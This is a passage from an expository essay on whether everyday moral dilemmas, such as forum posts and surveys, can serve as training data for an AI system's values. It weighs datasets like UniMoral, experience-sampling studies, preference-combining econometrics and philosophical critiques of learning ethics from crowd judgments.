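Researchers can get both forum verdicts and survey answers on the same cases, because they choose the source of a case separately from the way they collect judgments about it. They can take a case from somebody's life or write it themselves, and they can collect opinions that people volunteered or ask for new ones. The cases they write can be ordinary. *Decision-making in everyday moral conflict situations*, for example, presents a questionnaire about ordinary conflicts. The questionnaire's developers point out that most research has relied on abstract dilemmas.

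| | No researcher asks for the judgment | A researcher asks for the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from people's lives | Yudkin and colleagues: forum posts with commenters' verdicts | Chen and colleagues: forum posts shown to recruited adults |
| Cases that researchers wrote | No known study | *Decision-making in everyday moral conflict situations*: invented everyday conflicts |

An ordinary forum study and a vignette survey differ both in their cases and in how people judge them. Suppose forum commenters condemn 30 percent of the refusals to lend money that they read about, and survey respondents condemn 45 percent of those in vignettes. If recruited adults who read the forum posts condemn 42 percent, then 12 of the 15 percentage points come from how people judged and 3 from the cases. Researchers could also study invented cases that people judge without being asked, since people already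 argue about trolley problems online.

### UniMoral

Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, asked recruited participants about dilemmas from their UniMoral dataset, which has 288 derived from psychology and 200 derived from Reddit. Each dilemma appears in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

The psychology half started with 16 dilemmas from three established tests of moral reasoning. In one, a man considers stealing a drug that his dying wife needs. The researchers listed nine factors that might influence a decision, such as emotions, relationships and the law, and had a language model write variations of each dilemma for each factor. One result concerns Kevin, a police officer ordered to arrest his own cousin on circumstantial evidence.

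For the other half, they took posts from "Am I the Asshole?" and four similar forums and had a language model rewrite each one as a short dilemma with two possible actions. They drew 10,000 of the about 400,000 dilemmas at random, sorted them by topic into 200 clusters, and kept the most central dilemma in each. This gives variety but doesn't preserve how common each topic is, because a cluster of 500 posts and a cluster of five would each supply one dilemma.

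Three people judged each dilemma in each language. For 194 of the dilemmas, they chose an action, explained the choice and described its consequence. They also rated how well the action fitted four ethical principles (following rules, benefiting the majority, respecting rights and showing good character) and how much various factors had influenced them. For the other 294, they only chose an action. All participants then filled in questionnaires about their moral and cultural values.

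The paper reports a dataset of 5,256 answers in one place and 8,784 in another, and only the larger figure matches its counts for each language. Each participant in the short version judged 30 dilemmas, so only about 30 people supplied 60 percent of the answers in each language.

Speakers of all six languages rated good character highly. Arabic and Hindi speakers also stressed rights, Spanish speakers stressed the benefit to the majority, and Russian speakers stressed rules. Kumar and Jurgens suggest that cultural differences explain this pattern, but with so few people per language, it could also reflect who happened to sign up.

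They also report that participants chose the two actions almost equally often, and take this as a sign that preferences vary. This is poor evidence of variation, because the totals would also be even if everyone agreed about every dilemma and the action they preferred was listed first in half of them.

The only difference that Kumar and Jurgens report between the two halves is that language models did better on the psychology dilemmas. Three small models received some information about a participant, such as a self-description or earlier choices. They had to predict the participant's action, the principle behind it and the most important factor, and to write a likely consequence. The gap appeared in all four tasks, and was modest for actions and consequences and larger for principles and factors.

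Kumar and Jurgens think the psychology dilemmas contain clearer cues, while those from Reddit are noisier and more ambiguous. That may be right, although a model had already tidied up the Reddit posts. Writing each psychology dilemma around one factor may also have helped the models, since it probably makes that factor easier to identify. The gap for actions means little, because the models did not predict actions significantly better than chance.

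They do not report whether people answered the two halves differently, but the data could show it. Three people who choose at random between two actions will all agree a quarter of the time. If all three agreed on 60 percent of the psychology dilemmas and only 40 percent of the Reddit ones, the everyday cases would be more disputed.

UniMoral cannot show whether its participants agreed with the original commenters, because participants said what they would do themselves, while commenters said who was at fault. Participants also read a model's summary of the quarrel, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a post can change the verdict, at least when another model gives it.

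### Asking people as events happen

Even the Reddit half of UniMoral contains only quarrels that somebody thought worth posting. In experience sampling, researchers prompt people at random moments and ask what has just happened, much as Brunswik's assistant stopped a student during her day. In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) used this method with 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada, signalling them by phone five times a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. If so, they described it and rated emotions such as guilt.

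Participants sent 13,240 reports, of which 3,828, about three per person, mentioned a moral or immoral act. Good deeds made up 53 percent of these acts. The forum has few good deeds, so a model that has to recognise kindness as well as fault would learn little about kindness there.

People reported doing and receiving good acts more often than bad ones, but they were more than twice as likely to hear about a bad act as a good one. Forum posts are stories that people pass on, so they probably also overrepresent the bad acts in daily life.

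About half of the events concerned care or harm. Fairness accounted for 13.9 percent, honesty for 12.8 percent, and loyalty, authority and sanctity for about 5 percent each. These figures estimate how often each concern comes up in daily life, which neither a forum nor a set of vignettes can show.

Hofmann and colleagues also followed the same people through the day, which revealed sequences that a dataset of separate cases can't show. People who had done something good were more likely than average to report doing something bad later, and people who had received a kindness were more likely than average to do one themselves.

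However, these reports are not yet moral preferences. They record what people call moral or immoral, but usually not what else the person acting could have done, and when people report their own acts, no one else judges them. Researchers could add a question about the alternatives. They can also show the descriptions to other people. Hofmann and colleagues had 249 independent judges rate deeds that participants had committed, and the judges rated the deeds of religious and nonreligious participants about equally right or wrong.

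Other researchers have since used the method with different groups. *Morality in adolescent life* reports frequent moral events among 189 people aged 12 to 18, and *A Cross-Cultural Study of Everyday Moral Experiences* extends the original design to 20 countries.

Repeated prompts can alter the results, a problem called reactivity. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* distinguishes two forms. People may change their behaviour because they know they will be asked about it on their phone, or they may behave as before but report it differently. Someone who expects a question about good deeds might hold more doors open, or might start to count holding a door as a good deed.

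Researchers can rarely tell the two apart, because they have only the reports. In *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026) were able to by studying physical activity, which a sensor can measure. For a week, 315 American adults wore a motion sensor on the thigh and answered five prompts a day about how long they had been active or sitting. Some were randomly assigned to report on the past 120 minutes and others on the past five minutes.

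In the 120-minute group, reported activity fell relative to the activity measured by the sensor, at first by almost two minutes per hour with each day of the study. Toledo and colleagues found no such decline in the five-minute group and describe the effect in the 120-minute group as modest.

Hofmann and colleagues asked participants about the past hour, which lies between the two. No sensor can count moral acts, so nobody can check participants' reports against sensor data. Comparing the first day's reports with the third day's would reveal a gradual drift but miss any change that began with the first prompt. A shorter window would probably make the reports more accurate, but each prompt would capture fewer events.

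### Combining what people say with what they do

Experience sampling collects real events, but researchers cannot control their details as they can in vignettes, which are hypothetical. Transport economists have long faced the same trade-off. Records of actual journeys show what people do, but the faster option is often also more expensive, so it is hard to tell how much travellers care about time and how much about money. A survey can vary time and price separately, but people may not travel as they say they would. *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990) proposed estimating one model from both kinds of data.

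Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada applied this method for a rail operator in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* (1991). The operator ran four trains a day with high-grade carriages and wanted to know how many passengers it would gain by running more. The researchers recorded how 445 travellers had made their journey and asked them to rank train, bus and car under imagined conditions, such as 13 high-grade trains a day.

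As in the choice model used for kidney patients, each option gets a score that is a weighted sum of its features. The two sources have separate versions of the score:

actual choice: score = βx + a + noise

survey answer: score = βx + b + noise of a different size

Here x stands for features such as time and cost, and β for the weights people give them, which are the same in both sources. The terms a and b capture whatever favours an option in only one source, such as a wish to appear to favour trains. The number μ compares the noise in the two sources. If survey answers are noisier than real choices, μ is below 1 and shrinks the score differences in the survey. For example, if the score difference is 0.85 and μ is 0.5, 70 percent of people would choose the higher-scoring option in real life, but only 60 percent would choose it in the survey. Survey answers can therefore differ from real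 choices even when the values behind them are identical.

A computer then searches for the values that make both sets of data most probable. Morikawa and colleagues found about as much noise in the survey answers as in the actual choices. Their forecasts used the shared weights, the constants from the actual choices, and the appeal of the new trains as estimated from the survey. They predicted that the railway's share of journeys would rise from 73.5 to 77.4 percent.

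The combined model assumes that the same weights apply to actual journeys and survey answers, so it produces a single figure even when the two disagree. That assumption is doubtful here. Business travellers valued an hour of travel time at about 1,500 yen based on the actual journeys alone, about 400 yen based on the survey alone, and 560 yen in the combined model. The separate estimates were imprecise, so the gap could partly be chance. A standard test on the paper's fit statistics favours separate weights, but repeated answers from the same people make that evidence look stronger than it is.

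Researchers still use this method. Alsaleh, Farooq and Patterson (2026), in *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada*, combined about 80,000 trips recorded by a phone app with 622 answers to hypothetical questions, some about electric vehicles that participants did not yet use. A moral dataset could similarly combine many forum posts with a small survey on cases the forum lacks.

To link everyday moral text with experiments, researchers need some cases observed in both. The invented figures below show how this would work for loans to a brother.

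| Brother asks for | Say they would lend | Actually lend |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 60% | 50% |
| $200 | 80% | 88% |
| $500 | 71% | 73% (predicted) |

The survey overstates lending for the large loan and understates it for the small one, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct it. A developer can instead convert each percentage to a score, the logarithm of the odds. The scores for the large and small loans are 0.41 and 1.39 in the survey, and 0 and 1.99 in actual choices, so the actual scores are about twice as far apart. The $500 loan has a survey score of 0.90, which is 0.49 above the large loan's. Doubling that difference and adding it to the large loan's actual score of 0 gives a predicted score of about 1, or 73 percent. A straight line always fits two cases perfectly, so a developer would need more cases to test whether this one predicts well.

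Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, use survey answers only to identify each respondent's type, which avoids assuming shared weights. One jobseeker might report a 90 percent chance of taking a job whatever it pays, and another might report 90 percent if the wage is high and 10 percent otherwise. Both may be exaggerating, but their answers still clearly distinguish one type of person from the other.

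Suppose that half of all people are lenient about loans and half are strict, and that a survey identifies which are which. When asked to lend money for a holiday, lenient people agree 60 percent of the time and strict people 10 percent. Relatives have noticed, so they make 80 percent of their holiday requests to lenient people. The records would show that 50 percent of requests succeed (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10). If everyone received such a request, only 35 percent would succeed (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10). Researchers who know each person's type can calculate the 35 percent from the records.

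Méango and colleagues applied their method to health and work among older Americans. People predicted that poor health would raise their chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effect estimated from actual choices was smaller, and correcting for people's types hardly changed it. In this case, relying on people's predictions was more misleading than ignoring the differences between those who fell ill and those who did not.

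### When the actual choice may be a lapse

Morikawa and colleagues could treat actual journeys as the standard because they wanted to predict journeys. But a developer who wants to learn what people think is right needs to correct actual choices too, because people sometimes fall short of their own values.

The data cannot show how to divide the correction. Suppose people's survey answers about paying to spare a stranger pain score 2 points higher than their real choices, after allowing for noise. They may have overstated their generosity by 2 points, temptation may have lowered their conduct by 2 points, or each may account for 1 point. All three explanations fit the data equally well, because the model estimates only the difference between the two constants.

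A third measurement, such as whether people still defend their choice a week later, would help only if the developer decided that this considered view is closer to people's values than their survey answers or what they did.

Shared weights are also less plausible in ethics than in transport. People may give real money more weight than imagined money, which would change a weight and not just a constant. Researchers have observed only a few cases both ways, using staged choices with minor stakes such as small sums, missed meals and brief shocks. A calibration based on these might not hold for choices about hospital beds.

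The method looks more promising for combining two sets of judgments. Yudkin and colleagues have 5,090 posts with verdicts from both commenters and recruited raters. Researchers could use these posts to estimate how much noisier or harsher one group is than the other, then adjust the verdicts on other posts. Neither group's verdict is a lapse, though someone would still have to choose which group's harshness the model should learn.

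### Reweighting to the target cases

A dataset can have good labels and still contain the wrong mix of cases. Suppose a model errs on 8 percent of everyday cases and 30 percent of high-stakes ones. Its overall error depends on how many of each it meets:

99 everyday cases to 1 high-stakes case: 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 30 = 8.2%

70 everyday cases to 30 high-stakes cases: 0.70 × 8 + 0.30 × 30 = 14.6%

A developer who tests the model on the first mix and deploys it in the second will see errors nearly twice as often as expected, although the model has not changed.

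Reweighting corrects this by multiplying each test case's result by a weight, which is the share of that type of case in the target cases divided by its share in the test. Here, each high-stakes case would count 30 times (30% / 1%) and each everyday case about 0.7 times (70% / 99%). The developer can use the same weights in training, so the model does not neglect rare cases.

Large weights make the result less certain. A test of 1,000 cases in the first mix has only ten high-stakes cases. If the model gets three of them wrong, its true error rate on such cases could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the reweighted error could be about 8 to 25 percent. It is better to collect extra rare cases and then reduce their weight. Morikawa and colleagues did this with bus passengers, who made up 20 percent of their sample but only 1.6 percent of actual trips.

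The developer also has to know the target mix. Experience sampling can show how often moral events of each kind happen, but people won't consult an AI system about all of them. Records of what users ask would be a better guide, but the developer has those only after the system is in use. Weighting also works only if cases within a category are alike. A forum post about whether to override a dying father's wishes may count as high-stakes, yet provide little evidence of how a model would divide scarce organs between strangers.

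Reweighting cannot make up for kinds of cases that are missing from the data. If the test has no high-stakes cases, the formula divides by zero, and the error on them could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The overall error on the 70:30 mix could then be anywhere from 5.6 to 35.6 percent, however many everyday cases the developer adds. Méango and colleagues' method has the same limit. If relatives never asked strict people for holiday money, researchers could not calculate from the records how often strict people would lend it.

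## Whether everyday dilemmas can stand in for the values an AI should learn

A well-sampled and well-weighted dataset still only records what people think about other people's quarrels. To use it as a guide for an AI system, a developer has to accept a chain of four claims:

1. The everyday cases resemble the target cases.
2. The verdicts on them express people's moral judgments.
3. Those judgments are a good guide to what ought to be done.
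4. What is right for a person in that situation is also right for an AI system in its role.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true in a given case, all four would be true in only about 41 percent of cases. Arguments from survey answers depend on the same claims, so a weakness in one doesn't automatically favour surveys over forums.

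### Whether the cases match

The main reason to train an AI system on everyday cases is that people will probably ask it about relatives and colleagues far more often than about runaway trolleys. Yudkin and colleagues describe everyday dilemmas as commonplace, mild, social and usually about one's own conduct. Family was the most common subject on the forum, at 21 percent of posts, followed by the office at 8.4 percent. Relational transgressions were more prominent in dilemmas between people who were close, while questions of politeness were more prominent between people who were not. A model trained only on scenarios about strangers would therefore have little evidence to draw on when someone asks about a sibling.

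Everyday posts also leave open some things that invented scenarios settle in advance. *Embracing complexity*, a bioethics paper, notes that thought experiments usually specify which ethical question the case raises, allow only a few choices and stipulate the result of each. In the loan vignette, the woman can only lend or refuse. In life she could pay her brother's landlord directly, and she couldn't be sure that this would keep him housed. An AI system that helps her should notice such options, but few tests check for this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that they focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios. Forum posts only partly solve this problem, because commenters all answer the same question about blame.

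The main argument against everyday data is that common cases may not be the important ones. Suppose one question in 10,000 is about something grave, such as a colleague who seems to be planning violence, and the rest are about everyday matters such as loans. If a bad answer to the grave question does 50,000 times as much harm, and the system errs equally often on both kinds, the grave question accounts for about five sixths of the expected harm. The forum's moderators remove posts about violence, so its data would contain almost nothing on that question.

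The commenters were judging only the woman's refusal, which affects one brother. An assistant that leaned slightly towards refusal could change how millions of families lend money.

Some situations will also be unlike anything in the data. Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi, which learned mostly from everyday judgments, called genocide wrong but okay "if it creates jobs". Today's models are unlikely to make such a crude mistake, but developers still need to test a model on unusual cases to confirm that it extends everyday judgments sensibly.

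A system can also fail in a rare case before any moral preference comes into play. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, describes the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car hit in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the street. Better evidence about whom a car should spare would not have helped her, because the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a person or another object and made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

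Everyday data would be more useful for grave cases if people's judgments about small losses carried over to large ones. Gold and colleagues report that an earlier study found the standard pattern of trolley judgments when the losses were jobs, income or property instead of lives. But other experiments have found that people judge cases about money differently from cases about deaths, so a developer would have to test whether judgments carry over for each kind of case.

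### The case for extraordinary scenarios

Some psychologists avoid everyday material. For *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* (2022), Körner and Deutsch wrote 38 dilemmas based on historical events. In one, the head of a French medical agency must decide in 2007 whether to adopt a new criterion of death for organ donors. The criterion would make many more organs usable, but in rare cases a patient who met it could have been revived.

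Körner and Deutsch wanted their dilemmas to be realistic, and they partly succeeded. On seven-point scales, 244 Americans rated them less absurd than trolley-type dilemmas (4.05 against 4.68) and easier to take seriously (5.47 against 5.02). But the researchers also wanted the situations to be extraordinary. The dilemmas were meant to set following a moral rule against producing the best outcome, and Körner and Deutsch give two reasons for thinking that extraordinary situations do this better.

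One problem with everyday dilemmas is that the losses they involve, unlike death, can be compensated. A respondent who reads about a sister deciding whether to lend her brother money may assume that he will find it elsewhere, or that she will make it up to him later. The conflict then disappears, and the answer no longer shows which principle the respondent puts first.

The other reason is that the consequences of everyday choices are uncertain. If refusing the loan might turn out well for everyone, a respondent can choose it for that reason, without deciding whether a duty to a brother outweighs other needs. In one of the historical dilemmas, conjoined twins will both die without an operation that is certain to kill one of them, so a respondent cannot hope for an outcome that is good for everyone.

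The new set also fixes a flaw in trolley-type dilemmas, where the option that saves more people always requires action, so a person who chooses it may care about outcomes or may just prefer to act. In some of Körner and Deutsch's dilemmas, acting means following the rule instead, such as paying a ransom that saves ten hostages but leaves a larger number of others worse off.

This is a good argument about how to isolate a principle, but an AI system will usually face the uncertainty and extra options that Körner and Deutsch remove. A person's choice between two isolated principles may not show how she would combine them with other considerations. Their cases are more directly useful for systems that inform public decisions. Körner and Deutsch point out that few people make such decisions themselves, but citizens judge them from a distance when they vote on euthanasia or assess a government's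 response to a pandemic.

*In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), by the psychologist Mook, defends artificial studies more broadly. Mook argued, against a common criticism, that many researchers never meant to claim their laboratory results would hold in ordinary life. They may want to test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or to show that something can happen even if it rarely does. One of his examples was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which clung to a cloth "mother" rather than to a wire one that gave milk. Wild monkeys meet neither, but the result still counted against the theory that infants become attached to whoever feeds them.

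A moral survey can work the same way. Suppose researchers want to know whether people think a duty to lend comes from kinship itself or only from the shared history that usually goes with it. They could describe a brother whom the woman has never met. Hardly anyone is in that position, so the answers would be almost useless for estimating how people judge ordinary loans. But if respondents still judged refusing him more harshly than refusing a stranger, kinship would seem to matter on its own. A model that had learned this could apply it to a loan request from a newly discovered half-sister.

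Results from artificial studies also hold in ordinary life more often than critics expect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* describes a 1999 comparison of laboratory and field research on 38 topics, which found a lot of agreement. Gregory Mitchell's larger follow-up also found agreement overall, though less in social psychology than in research on workplaces. Both comparisons concern the size and direction of effects, which is what Mook's defence covers. But an artificial sample of cases is a real handicap for a developer who needs to estimate a frequency, such as the share of people who condemn a particular refusal.

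### Whether the verdicts are moral judgments

Yudkin and colleagues acknowledge that asking whether someone is "the asshole" may invite judgments of character rather than of right and wrong. The woman could be within her rights to refuse the loan and still get a YTA verdict for laughing at her brother as she did so. A model trained on that label might learn that refusing was wrong. The ratings in their second study suggest that judgments of character do not distort the broad pattern, but they could still affect the verdicts on particular posts.

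Delphi's training data have a similar problem, according to *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a critique by Zeerak Talat, Hagen Blix and colleagues. When asked about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, Delphi answered "It's bad". That is sensible advice, but drinking the milk wrongs nobody. Delphi also advised Mormons not to drink coffee, which is a religious rule. The word "should" is ambiguous too. Someone who asks "should I do my homework?" may want to know what she would enjoy, what would serve her goals or what the rules require, and the critics think only the last could be an ethical question.

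Jiang and colleagues deliberately included both moral norms and social conventions, citing recent work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between them. This is a reasonable defense of including manners, since rudeness can be a way of treating someone badly, but it doesn't justify including the soy milk example, which is about health.

Surveys can also fail to separate moral judgments from other kinds. Körner and Deutsch asked how "appropriate" each action was, a word that could cover law, custom or good sense as well as morality. But researchers can add a question about whether the act was morally wrong and compare the answers. The known gap between what people say and what they do matters less here, because someone can sincerely condemn an act that she later commits. This is the easiest of the four claims to check and repair.

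### From what people think to what is right

Even if the verdicts are sincere moral judgments about the right cases, they are facts about what people believe, and the developer wants to know how a system ought to act. Talat and colleagues think the Delphi project moved from the first to the second without an argument. Delphi's developers said they were describing people's beliefs. Talat and colleagues argue that a program that replies "It's rude" to a new situation is making a moral judgment, and therefore prescribing how things ought to be.

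Talat and colleagues object most strongly to averaging moral opinions. In a contest that Francis Galton reported in 1907, people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess came very close to the actual weight. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way, since the ox has a weight that anyone can check. An average of moral opinions tends to reflect the majority or the status quo. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could learn those prejudices as correct answers.

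Talat and colleagues also think that ethics consists partly in the dissent and argument through which moral views improve, so a snapshot of opinion can't replace it. Slavery, for example, once had wide support in the United States and lost it because people dissented and argued. Someone who disagrees with a trained model's judgment, unlike someone who disagrees with a neighbour, has nobody to ask for reasons, because no individual crowdworker holds that judgment or answers for it. Talat and colleagues use the phrase "populism without democracy" to describe deriving moral rules from existing judgments in this way.

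In reply, Jiang and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "normative". In philosophy it refers to how people should behave, while in social science it can refer to how most people do behave. The World Values Survey has reported the moral views of thousands of people since 1981 without endorsing them, and Jiang and colleagues say Delphi's output can be read the same way. They add that reading it as more than a report of people's views would require arguments they do not make, and that nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority.

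The comparison fits the dataset but fits the website less well. The World Values Survey reports the percentage of a country's people who hold a view, whereas Delphi's visitors saw a verdict with no indication of who held it or how many disagreed. A system that told users "most of the Americans we asked would call this rude" would fit the defence much better. The defence also fails once a system acts on its predictions, because a car that brakes for one person and not for another is not reporting anybody's opinion.

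Jiang and colleagues have a stronger answer to another criticism. Talat and colleagues argue that conflicting judgments are expected in a description of people's views, but can't all belong to a single account of what is right. Jiang and colleagues reply that only the final principles have to be consistent. Moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and revise them until they fit together, much as scientists correct inconsistent measurements. Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts in quite this way.

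None of this depends on where the judgments came from. The earlier objection that a good survey can accurately record an unjust preference applies here too. Better methods estimate people's views more accurately, but they don't bring those views any closer to what is right.

### What philosophers use dilemmas for

LaCroix raises a related objection to using moral dilemmas as benchmarks. A benchmark is a dataset together with a metric, such as the share of images that a program labels correctly. If the Moral Machine's data were used as a benchmark, the metric would be how closely a system's choices match the average human choice, so survey data would stand in for moral facts.

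Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 to explain why people's reactions differ between cases, and psychologists later borrowed it for the same purpose. Her paper was about abortion, on which most readers already had firm opinions, while they had none about trolleys. LaCroix writes the result as a conditional: if people have certain intuitions, then a particular principle explains them. This does not establish that diverting the trolley is right. A dilemma is meant to be hard, and LaCroix concludes that grading a machine on its answer is a category mistake.

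One could reply that a question designed to be hard may still have a better answer. The argument is also weaker for everyday cases, because nobody designed the loan quarrel to have no solution, and nearly everyone agrees about some forum posts. A model that excuses a man who stole from his sick mother has presumably made a mistake, regardless of why Foot devised the trolley problem.

But part of LaCroix's objection does apply to forum posts, and he extends it to *Scruples*. Even on easy cases, a score measures only how closely a model agrees with the people who labelled them. Someone who thinks there are no objective moral facts might answer that such agreement is the best available measure. LaCroix accepts this but calls it beside the point, because researchers often write as if they were measuring ethics itself. If the habit spreads, a company could advertise a car as ethical because it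 scored well on a set of trolley problems, and buyers would not know that the score measured how popular the car's choices were.

### Judgments as evidence

A developer can accept most of these criticisms and still use the data by treating people's judgments as evidence of what is right rather than as the standard for it. A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, but it doesn't make the patient ill, and a doctor will ignore it if the patient has just drunk hot tea. Similarly, a developer could treat wide condemnation of an act as a reason to think it wrong, but discount the condemnation if it turned out to rest on a false rumour.

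The strength of such evidence depends on the people judging. Jiang and colleagues suggest that if moral truths exist, many judgments might converge on them, as many guesses about the number of marbles in a jar can average out close to the truth. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows when this works for yes-or-no questions. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time. Larger numbers therefore help when people are more often right than wrong, and make things worse when they are more often wrong, as they may be when they share a prejudice. Moral questions, unlike the marbles, can't be settled by a count that would show which case applies.

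In ethics, a judgment can be checked only against other judgments, including judgments about general principles. The philosopher John Rawls built a method on this, and Jiang and colleagues present it as the basis for Delphi. In 1951 he proposed looking for principles that would explain people's judgments about particular cases. By 1971 he held that ethics must work "from both ends", so that people sometimes revise a principle because it has unacceptable results, and sometimes give up a popular judgment because it violates a principle they have better reason to keep. He called the result reflective equilibrium.

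Rawls also limited which judgments to start from. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he wanted judgments from reasonable, informed people with nothing to gain from the outcome. They had to look into the facts, give everyone concerned a fair chance to state their side, and feel certain of their judgment. Few forum verdicts would qualify, because the brother never states his side and people post mainly when the right answer is in doubt. Survey answers do better in some respects, since respondents have no stake and the vignette supplies the facts. But people who reversed their choices between two kidney patients from one session to the next can hardly have been certain.

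Treating people's judgments only as evidence keeps the data useful, but the developer then has to decide which judgments to trust and which principles can overrule them. Neither forums nor surveys supply those decisions. According to Jiang and colleagues, one attraction of learning from examples was that it reduced the role of the researchers' own values. This approach brings much of that role back, though it at least makes the researchers' choices visible.

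### Instructions, preferences, interests and values

The purpose of the evidence also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes several things that developers might align an AI system with. Four of them differ in the loan case. Suppose the woman asks an AI system to draft a message to her brother.

| Target | What the system would follow | In the loan case |
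|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | She asks for a message agreeing to the loan |
| Revealed preferences | What her past choices suggest she wants | She usually gives in when he telephones |
| Interests | What is good for her | The loan would leave her unable to pay her own rent |
| Values | What is morally right | Her brother may lose his home, but he never repaid her last time |

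Gabriel finds problems with relying on any of the first three alone. A system may take instructions too literally or follow harmful ones. People's choices can reflect mistakes, or a wish to hurt someone. One person's interests can conflict with another's. Aligning a system with values avoids these problems but raises the question of whose values to use, since people disagree about morality. Gabriel therefore thinks the central task is to find fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their disagreements, rather than to discover the true morality. He considers several ways to find such principles, including looking for doctrines that people with different beliefs already share, such as human rights, and asking what people would choose without knowing their own place in society.

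Forum verdicts are mainly evidence about values, because commenters judge whether the woman was at fault and usually know little about what would be good for her. Gabriel's proposal also narrows the gap between "is" and "ought" somewhat. If a system needs principles that people can accept, what people think is directly relevant, whether or not it is true. A gap remains because a person's quick verdict on a stranger's post can differ from what they would endorse on reflection.

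Someone might hope to avoid these verdicts altogether by inferring people's values from their behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone can't settle what someone values. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions. The observed behaviour π is the result:

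π = *p*(*R*)

An observer sees only π, and many pairs of *p* and *R* produce it. Suppose the woman lends money every time her brother calls. Three extreme explanations fit perfectly:

- She wants to lend, and always does what she wants.
- She wants to refuse, and always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing at all, and lends out of a fixed habit.

More observations can't help, because each explanation can be adjusted to fit everything she does. Choosing the simplest theory that fits, as scientists often do, may not help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that extreme explanations like these are among the simplest, or very nearly so. Most people would believe that she loves her brother, needs her savings and finds it hard to say no on the telephone. That explanation is probably more complicated, since it has to describe both her wants and her particular weaknesses.

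A developer therefore needs a model of human error that does not come from the behaviour itself. The developer could assume, for example, that the choices people regret were usually mistakes. Verdicts have the same problem, because typing "NTA" is also behaviour. To read it as a moral judgment, a developer must assume that the commenter meant it and was not just following the crowd.

People understand one another's wants reasonably well because they share many assumptions about the mistakes people make. A developer can build those assumptions into a system, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that the developer can't get them from the data. Some of the assumptions are also moral. For example, anyone who calls the woman's giving in on the telephone a mistake is already taking a view about what she should do.

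### Whether machines and people have the same duties

Knowing exactly what the woman ought to do would still not tell us what an AI system ought to do. Several experiments suggest that people hold machines and humans to different norms. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) told participants about a runaway train in a mine that would kill four people unless someone switched it onto a track where it would kill one. Some participants were told that a repairman had to decide, and others that a repair robot did. Participants expected the robot to sacrifice the one person more than they expected the man to, and they blamed the robot more than the man for not doing so.

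The difference depends partly on how people picture the machine. In a follow-up, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and colleagues added drawings of the robot. Participants who saw a mechanical-looking robot blamed it more for doing nothing than for acting, the reverse of how they judged a human. The reversal disappeared when the robot looked like a person.

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo and colleagues gave people dozens of scenarios in which either a person or a machine caused harm, and concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray found that people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, medicine, law and the military, even when the decisions turned out well. For some decisions, then, many people would say that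 an AI system should leave the choice to a human.

These findings, too, are about opinion. People might be wrong to expect more sacrifice from a robot, and some of their reactions seem poorly considered, since they depend on what the robot looks like. But the experiments show that a developer who copies judgments about humans into a machine can't assume the public would approve.

There are also reasons for different norms for an assistant that don't depend on anyone's reactions. The woman is entitled to refuse her brother because the money is hers, but what an assistant may do with it depends on what she has authorised. She can favour her own side in a family quarrel, while the same assistant may be helping her brother with his reply. Most importantly, commenters judge her act, not the assistant's. A verdict that she was "not the asshole" for refusing doesn't settle whether the assistant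 should draft the refusal, mention that her brother could be evicted, or say anything about her decision at all.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone the system affects should help negotiate those standards. They reject the common assumption that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity as a whole. They argue that preferences leave out the reasons behind them, that some values can't be ranked on a single scale, and that consistent preferences aren't necessarily acceptable.

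Human professions already work somewhat like this. A lawyer's duties of confidentiality and honesty to the court come from the role, not from averaging what clients want or summarizing what the public thinks of the clients. A role can also let people with very different values use the same system, because they need to agree only on how it should treat them.

No established profession matches a general-purpose assistant, which may act as editor, tutor and confidant within an hour. Professional standards took a long time to develop, and some protected the profession more than the public. Negotiations can also favour the most powerful party. And if the parties can't agree on whether an assistant should volunteer moral advice, appealing to its role won't settle the question.

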